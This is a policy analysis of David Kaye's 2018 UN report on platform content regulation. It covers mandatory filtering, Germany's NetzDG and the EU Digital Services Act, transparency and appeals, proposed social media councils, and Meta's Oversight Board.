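Kaye's second claim, in paragraph 67, is that laws requiring "proactive" monitoring or filtering are inconsistent with the right to privacy and likely to amount to pre-publication censorship. This claim does not depend on how accurate the filters are. EFF endorsed his recommendation against such laws.

Kaye does not develop the privacy argument at length. The concern is that a filter must inspect everyone's posts to find the forbidden ones, including posts by people whom nobody suspects of anything. This is a powerful objection to scanning private messages, but a weaker one to scanning public posts, which users want strangers to read.

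The censorship argument applies to both. Under the three-part test, a State must show that restricting a particular piece of expression is necessary. With a mandatory filter, software blocks the post first, and someone considers the reasons later, if at all. The public also cannot object to the blocking, because it never sees the post.

Legally required filters raise concerns that voluntary ones don't, even though both have the same effect on the user. A company can switch off a voluntary filter that works badly. If the law requires the filter and punishes the company for what gets through, the company has a reason to keep it and make it stricter. Unlike the company, the State is also directly bound by Article 19.

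Paragraph 67 has no exception for known child abuse images, although Kaye accepts elsewhere that companies widely use hash matching to find them. His reasons do not support a rule this broad. A law requiring public platforms to block copies of specific images that a court had already found illegal would involve little guesswork about context. His arguments are much stronger against compulsory filters for "extremism" or hate speech.

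Article 13 of the EU's draft copyright directive would have led platforms to scan uploads for protected works, and Kaye cited it as an example of a new form of prior restraint. A filter can recognise a song but is less reliable at identifying parody. The EU adopted a revised version in 2019 as Article 17. Poland challenged it, but the EU's Court of Justice upheld it in 2022. The Court accepted that large platforms would in practice need automatic filters and that this restricted expression, but found the safeguards sufficient. It added that a filter that could not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would be incompatible with freedom of expression. The Court therefore accepted much of Kaye's reasoning against compulsory filtering but rejected the complete ban he wanted.

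### Deadlines and quiet requests

Governments can encourage filtering without requiring it. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG) gave large social networks 24 hours after a complaint to remove manifestly illegal posts and generally seven days to remove other illegal ones. The law did not require companies to search for illegal posts, but they risked fines of up to €50 million for repeatedly failing to remove them and no fine for deleting lawful posts. Kaye feared that companies would respond by removing lawful speech, and he objected to making them, rather than public institutions, decide complex questions of fact and law. Germany replaced most of NetzDG in 2024, when EU rules took over.

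Kaye discusses Germany's NetzDG, which referred to specified criminal offences, alongside much vaguer rules. Kenya's guidelines for its 2017 elections gave platforms 24 hours to take down accounts spreading "undesirable political contents". China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies to monitor their networks and report violations, including "false" information that disrupts the social or economic order. All three rely on companies to judge speech quickly and without a court.

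In March 2018 the European Commission issued a non-binding recommendation on illegal content, which Kaye described differently in two reports. In the first, he wrote that the Commission had recommended that member States create legal duties to monitor and filter content. In the second, he wrote that it had called on platforms to use automatic filters against terrorist content, with human review in some cases. The difference matters because paragraph 67 is about legal requirements, not requests to companies.

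Yet companies can find government requests hard to refuse. After Pakistan had blocked YouTube for three years, Google set up a local version open to government removal demands. Israel and Facebook reportedly agreed to work together against "incitement", and Israel's justice minister claimed that Facebook had granted nearly all the government's requests over a few months in 2016. Neither side published the details. The EU's police agency has an Internet Referral Unit that reports terrorist and violent extremist content to companies, and Australia has a similar arrangement. Because such referrals usually rely on a platform's own rules, they fall outside Kaye's rule against mandatory filters, but his demand for a court order still applies to them.

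### Smart regulation and the Digital Services Act

Kaye uses the term "smart regulation" for laws that require companies to be transparent and provide remedies, without dictating viewpoints. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, is a good test of this approach. It regulates online services across the EU and has extra rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there.

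| Kaye's condition | The Digital Services Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No compulsory monitoring or filtering | Forbids general duties to monitor users' content | Largely meets it |
| Transparency and remedy | Requires reasons for removals, a complaints process and public reports | Meets it |
| Courts decide what is lawful | Lets administrative authorities as well as courts order action, and makes companies assess users' complaints of illegality | Fails it |
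| No viewpoint-based rules | Leaves the definition of illegal content to other laws, but requires the largest platforms to reduce "systemic risks" | Disputed |
| Proportionate penalties | Allows fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover | Depends on their use |

The dispute over viewpoints comes from the Act's duty to reduce risk, which requires the largest platforms to assess and mitigate their effects on matters such as civic discourse, elections, public security and public health. CELE, the Argentine research centre, objected in 2025 that duties to reduce "risk" reach lawful speech. For example, a false but legal rumour about a vaccine could count as a risk to public health. The Act does not order the platform to delete the rumour, but the platform may delete it to satisfy the regulator.

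The Act requires platforms to consider freedom of expression, among other rights, and to keep their measures reasonable and proportionate. Platforms need not delete anything, and could instead change how their recommendation systems work. These are real safeguards, but they do not answer CELE's objection, because someone still has to decide whether a platform has done enough about lawful posts. The objection applies more to the risk duties than to the Act's rules on explanations and complaints, which are close to what Kaye asked for.

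Kaye's report does not specify who should enforce smart regulation. Irene Khan, who succeeded him as Special Rapporteur in 2020, called for independent regulation in a June 2026 report. A regulator that is independent of government, examines companies' systems and leaves individual posts to the courts would be consistent with both reports. The Digital Services Act only partly fits this model, because it requires national regulators to be independent but gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, the main power over the largest platforms.

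## Transparency, appeals and remedy

Kaye proposes smart regulation in which States would require transparency and remedy from companies. In 2018, companies offered little of either in relation to their own rules. Kaye asks for four kinds of disclosure, and a company can do well on one while publishing nothing on the others. He also asks companies to tell users what happened to their posts, let them appeal, and repair the harm caused by wrongful removals.

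### Four kinds of disclosure

Suppose the police ask a platform to take down a video of an officer hitting a protester. They cite the platform's own rule against violent content rather than a law, and the platform deletes the video everywhere.

In 2018 many companies already published yearly totals of the legal demands they received from each government. Most of these reports would have left out the police request, because it was not a legal demand. In paragraph 52 Kaye asks companies to count such informal requests too, along with removals under joint schemes such as the EU's code of conduct on hate speech. He wants the figures broken down by subject and type of response, and he wants companies to keep the correspondence and consider giving copies to an outside archive. Twitter had begun to publish some figures on requests that officials made under its rules. Kaye also wants States to publish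 their requests, which would let outsiders compare the two counts. If a country's police reported 200 requests and the platform reported 120, outsiders could ask both to explain the difference.

Data on government requests leave out everything a company removes on its own initiative or because a user complained. In paragraph 62, Kaye therefore asks for figures on removals under the company's own terms, including how many complaints it receives and how often it acts on them. Companies should also explain the part played by software, human moderators, ordinary users and "trusted flaggers", who are outside experts or organisations with a special channel for reporting posts. Such data can expose problems that reading the rules would not. For example, according to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years, Meta disclosed that the Arabic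 word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr", had led to more removals worldwide than any other word.

To understand why the rule against violent content made no exception for footage of police abuse, an outsider would need to know whom the company consulted and what it expected the rule to do. The number of removals would not explain this. In paragraph 55, Kaye asks companies to seek comments, confidentially if necessary, from users and experts on their human rights assessments, and to publish both the rules and the process that produced them. In 2025 the Oversight Board found that Meta's internal criteria for identifying hate groups' symbols were much broader than its public explanation, so users could not know what they were forbidden to post. Meta has promised to update the public explanation.

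Published decisions, which Kaye calls "case law" in paragraph 63, would show how a company applies a rule to a particular post. If the platform had published a decision to leave up a similar video, the protester could ask for the same treatment. The decisions would not need to be as detailed as court judgments. But a company might publish only the cases that make it look careful, which is presumably why Kaye asks for representative ones. Even a fair selection cannot show how often moderators follow the published decisions, so the removal figures would still be necessary.

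Kaye took much of his evidence about secrecy from Ranking Digital Rights, a group that scores technology companies on their policies and disclosures. The group's *UN Human Rights Council report on platform content regulation* supported his findings with its 2018 index. The index found that few companies showed evidence of systematic human rights due diligence, especially on how they wrote and enforced their terms of service, and that their reporting was weakest on their private policing of content. The index added a year of data, but it came from a group whose earlier findings Kaye had already used. It also could not show whether a secretive company moderated content badly.

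Meta now tells users when a government request led to a removal and, unless the law prevents it, which government body made the request. But it has not published the data the Board requested on how accurately it enforces its rule against violence and incitement. Outsiders can therefore learn more about government pressure on Meta than about Meta's own mistakes, as Kaye also complained in 2018.

### A protest post

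Suppose a student posts at 11 a.m. that a march has a new meeting place: "We hit the north bridge at two, the south one is closed." A classifier wrongly flags "hit" as a threat and removes the post.

The student first needs notice. Kaye heard complaints that users often received no notice or only a generic reason. Without notice, she may assume that her followers can still read the post, and if the platform says only that she broke its community standards, she cannot guess that software misunderstood one word. Kaye thinks companies can rely less on detailed individual notices if they explain their general approach well, but even a good annual report would come too late for her two o'clock deadline. Since 2024 Meta has told users which policy it thinks they broke.

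An appeal lets a user ask a platform to reconsider its decision. According to a footnote in Kaye's report, Facebook and Instagram allowed appeals only against account suspensions at the time. He pointed out that weak appeals favour people who report posts over people who write them. On the Oversight Board's recommendation, Meta later let users explain the context of a post when they appeal, which might persuade a moderator to restore it. In February 2024, Meta received more than 7 million appeals against removals under its hateful conduct rules, and 80 per cent of those users added an explanation.

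The platform restores the post after she wins her appeal, but the march is over and the people who went to the closed bridge have missed it. In paragraph 38, Kaye warns that removals and suspensions during a protest can damage political rights in ways that no company remedy addresses. He suggests that remedies could range from restoring a post and admitting the mistake to paying a settlement for harm to someone's reputation or other losses. An apology might clear the student of having made a threat, and money might help a trader who lost sales, but neither would let anyone attend the march. For posts like hers, quick review matters far more than a generous remedy afterwards. The platform should also correct the classifier so that it does not repeat the mistake at the next march.

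*Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026) describes a similar case. On 17 October 2026, during a day of nationwide protests, the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement against President Trump, went offline at about 1.30 p.m. Eastern time. Meta restored it after about 90 minutes, but the group could not post again until after 5 p.m. An hour later Meta apologised for an error, saying that very frequent activity had triggered an automated system. No Kings replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. Meta's spokesperson then said instead that an AI tool connected to the account had been reading profiles and posts in intense bursts.

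The group got its account back and received an apology, but the two explanations it was given do not match. Meta did not answer when Legum asked whether the Trump administration or its allies had contacted the company about No Kings. Legum reports no evidence that they had, but the full disclosure of informal requests that Kaye wanted would help settle such questions. The Oversight Board (2026) said that Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the error. It asked why the account was not in cross-check, a programme that can require human review before Meta acts against important civic groups. It also warned that wrongful removals before an election risk an "irreversible chill" on political participation.

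People without a national movement behind them may find it harder to get an account restored. SMEX, a digital rights group for West Asia and North Africa, described their difficulties in a 2026 submission to the Board about disabled accounts. Some users could not open the page that lists their violations, so they did not know what to appeal. Meta also said on its help page that it could not restore accounts disabled for severe violations, which SMEX called a "no-appeal practice". Because these complaints come from people who sought SMEX's help, they cannot show how common the failures are.

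Campaigners still use Kaye's report. SMEX's submission cited paragraph 46 to argue that Meta should support its account rules with aggregate data and examples of how it applies them. The Board expressed "due process concerns" about Meta's account bans in June, according to *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026).

### The social media council

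Press councils hear complaints from readers who think a newspaper has broken the industry's code of conduct. Kaye proposes a similar body for social media, citing a 2018 paper by the campaign group ARTICLE 19. If the platform rejected the student's appeal, she could take it to the council, which would hear complaints about both Facebook and Twitter.

The council would hear individual complaints that met certain criteria and collect public comments on recurring problems, such as companies removing too many posts about a particular subject. It could also publish its decisions, creating case law for the whole industry. Kaye thought companies could cooperate on remedies because some of their rules had begun to converge. He also hoped small companies and newcomers could afford to take part in an outside body.

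Kaye describes the council in only a few sentences and does not say who would fund it, who would choose its members or whether companies would have to obey it. If companies funded it, the members might hesitate to rule against them, while government funding could give officials the influence over speech that he wants to prevent. If the council could only advise, it would depend on companies' goodwill, but binding powers would make the choice of members much more contentious.

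It is also unclear which rules the council would apply. If it judged each complaint under the company's own rules, it might have to uphold Facebook's removal of a nude photograph but reject Reddit's removal of the same one. A common code would make decisions more consistent but leave platforms less room to differ. Kaye would want human rights law to guide the council either way, though that law often allows several answers. The criteria for complaints are also unspecified, and they matter because no council could hear millions of appeals.

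### How civil society received the report

In *GPD's response to David Kaye's report on Platform Content Regulation* (2018), Global Partners Digital welcomed the council but wanted it to do more than hear complaints. The group proposed minimum standards for how platforms write and enforce their rules and handle appeals. A global body drawn from several sectors would check compliance, publicly name platforms that fell short and recommend improvements.

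Global Partners Digital's objection is a good one, because a council that hears complaints depends on users noticing a problem and deciding to pursue it. If a classifier wrongly removes thousands of posts in a language that few complainants speak, the council may never hear of it. Someone who examined the whole system could find the pattern without waiting for an appeal. But the group would have relied on publicity to make platforms comply, so it did not solve the problem of enforcement.

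WITNESS, which works with people who film human rights abuses, compared Kaye's recommendations with its own. It attributed YouTube's deletions of Syrian footage to automated tools, and argued that companies should consult the people affected by such tools before introducing them. It agreed with Kaye on audits and assessing new rules in advance, and urged companies to look beyond English-speaking and Western European organisations. EFF described his recommendations to companies as "robust, even radical" and those to States as slightly more standard.

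The Association for Progressive Communications, an international network of digital rights groups, turned the report into an illustrated guide, *Reorienting rules for rights* (2018). The guide mostly restates Kaye's recommendations. Kaye had suggested that companies might send copies of government requests to an outside archive, and the guide adds that the council could be that archive.

ARTICLE 19 held a public discussion with Kaye in Geneva two days after he presented the report. In its announcement of the event, *How secure is free expression in private hands?* (2018), ARTICLE 19 complained that Human Rights Council resolutions had largely neglected State pressure on companies and had not adequately considered companies' own responsibilities. Kaye's report addressed both subjects.

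Kaye had cited submissions from all six organisations, including Ranking Digital Rights, and used Global Partners Digital's as his source for the passage on writing human rights standards into terms of service. The organisations' approval therefore shows that he represented much of the digital rights movement well, but it is weak evidence that he persuaded people outside it. The proposal for wider oversight is more informative because it came from an organisation that otherwise agreed with him.

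### The Oversight Board

The Oversight Board is the best-known body of this kind, but it covers only Meta. Facebook announced the plan in 2018, and the Board chose its first cases in October 2020. Users must first exhaust Meta's own appeals, according to the Oversight Board (2024). The Board then selects a few of the cases it receives. Meta must obey the Board's decision on a post unless doing so could break the law. The Board's policy recommendations are advisory, but Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

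Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust and cannot take back committed money if it dislikes a decision. The trust covers the Board's operations up to 2027. Meta chose the first co-chairs and helped them choose the other original members, but in 2023 it stopped taking part in selecting new ones. According to its five-year review, the Board had 21 members, about half the 40 that its charter had called likely. The Board had also hoped that other platforms would set up independent oversight or work with it, but it acknowledges in the review that none had done so.

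Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes under the EU's Digital Services Act, is closer to Kaye's proposal in that it covers several companies. The table compares the two bodies with the council.

| | Kaye's proposed council | Oversight Board | Appeals Centre Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | The whole industry | Meta | Several platforms in the EU |
| Force of decisions | Not specified | Binding on posts, advisory on policy | Not binding |
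| Caseload | Not specified | 12 to 16 decisions a year, as of 2023 | 43,000 disputes received in the year to September 2026 |

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) says that the centre overturned 74 per cent of platforms' decisions when it could review the content. That figure covers only disputed decisions, and the centre often could not review the content. It asked Google for more than 850 items during the year and received two. It also had little information about how often platforms carried out its decisions. A council with wide coverage but no power to demand evidence could have the same problems.

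The Oversight Board's weakness is that it decides so few cases. At 16 a year, it would need more than 400,000 years to decide the appeals about hateful conduct that Meta received in one month of 2024. Helfer and Land (2023) write in *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future* that the Board had no authority over how Meta ranks posts in the news feed, over political advertising or over removals that Meta made to comply with local law. The Board began to pilot reviews of account bans only in 2026. Critics have called it a sham, and Douek has doubted that so few individual decisions can have much effect on moderation at this scale.

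The legal scholars Helfer and Land accept that these limits are serious but view the Board more favourably. They compare it to international human rights tribunals, which also face far more complaints than they can handle and depend on the continued support of their creators. These tribunals have still influenced governments by explaining the law and pressing for policy changes. In their view, the Board should be judged mainly by whether it changes Meta's rules and systems, and the advisory status of its recommendations may even help it expand its influence gradually.

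The Board's review offers some support for this argument. The Board reports that Meta has implemented 75 per cent of its more than 300 recommendations. After Meta changed its treatment of "shaheed", the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word rose by 19.5 per cent. After the Board found that an Iranian protest slogan meant "down with Khamenei" and was not a literal death threat, Instagram posts using it rose by 29 per cent across the same pages, groups and accounts. The Board was measuring its own success, and news events could account for part of both increases. The 75 per cent figure also gives every recommendation equal weight, although Meta has declined or delayed some that would expose its errors.

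Even so, one change to a rule can affect more people than decades of rulings on single posts. The Board is better at putting pressure on Meta than at giving ordinary users a remedy. The *Human Rights Review* (2019), which Facebook commissioned from BSR, a business and human rights consultancy, had argued that providing remedies should be one of the Board's main functions. The comparison with human rights tribunals is weakest on funding, because the Board depends on the one company it judges.

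### Did Kaye influence the Board?

Facebook's idea for its Oversight Board came before Kaye's report. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, talked about a kind of "Supreme Court" for the company in an interview published on 2 April 2018, four days before the date on the report and almost two months before its release. The Board also lacks the industry-wide reach that was central to Kaye's proposal.

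There is better evidence that Kaye influenced the standards the Board applies. The draft charter of January 2019 mentioned only Facebook's own rules and values. That May, Kaye (2019), in *UN Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Expression calls for oversight board's review*, asked Zuckerberg to include human rights law. Ranking Digital Rights' *Facebook's Oversight Board needs a broader mandate that integrates human rights principles* recorded that he reused language from his 2018 report about companies' "vague assertions of community interests". Under the final charter, published in September, the Board was to consider human rights norms protecting free expression.

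Ranking Digital Rights and other groups made recommendations similar to Kaye's, and BSR was working on its review for Facebook from May. Helfer and Land place Kaye's 2018 report among the growing calls for platforms to use human rights law, and cite his letter as part of the consultation on the charter. He probably helped get human rights into the charter, but the published record does not show whether Facebook would have added them without him.
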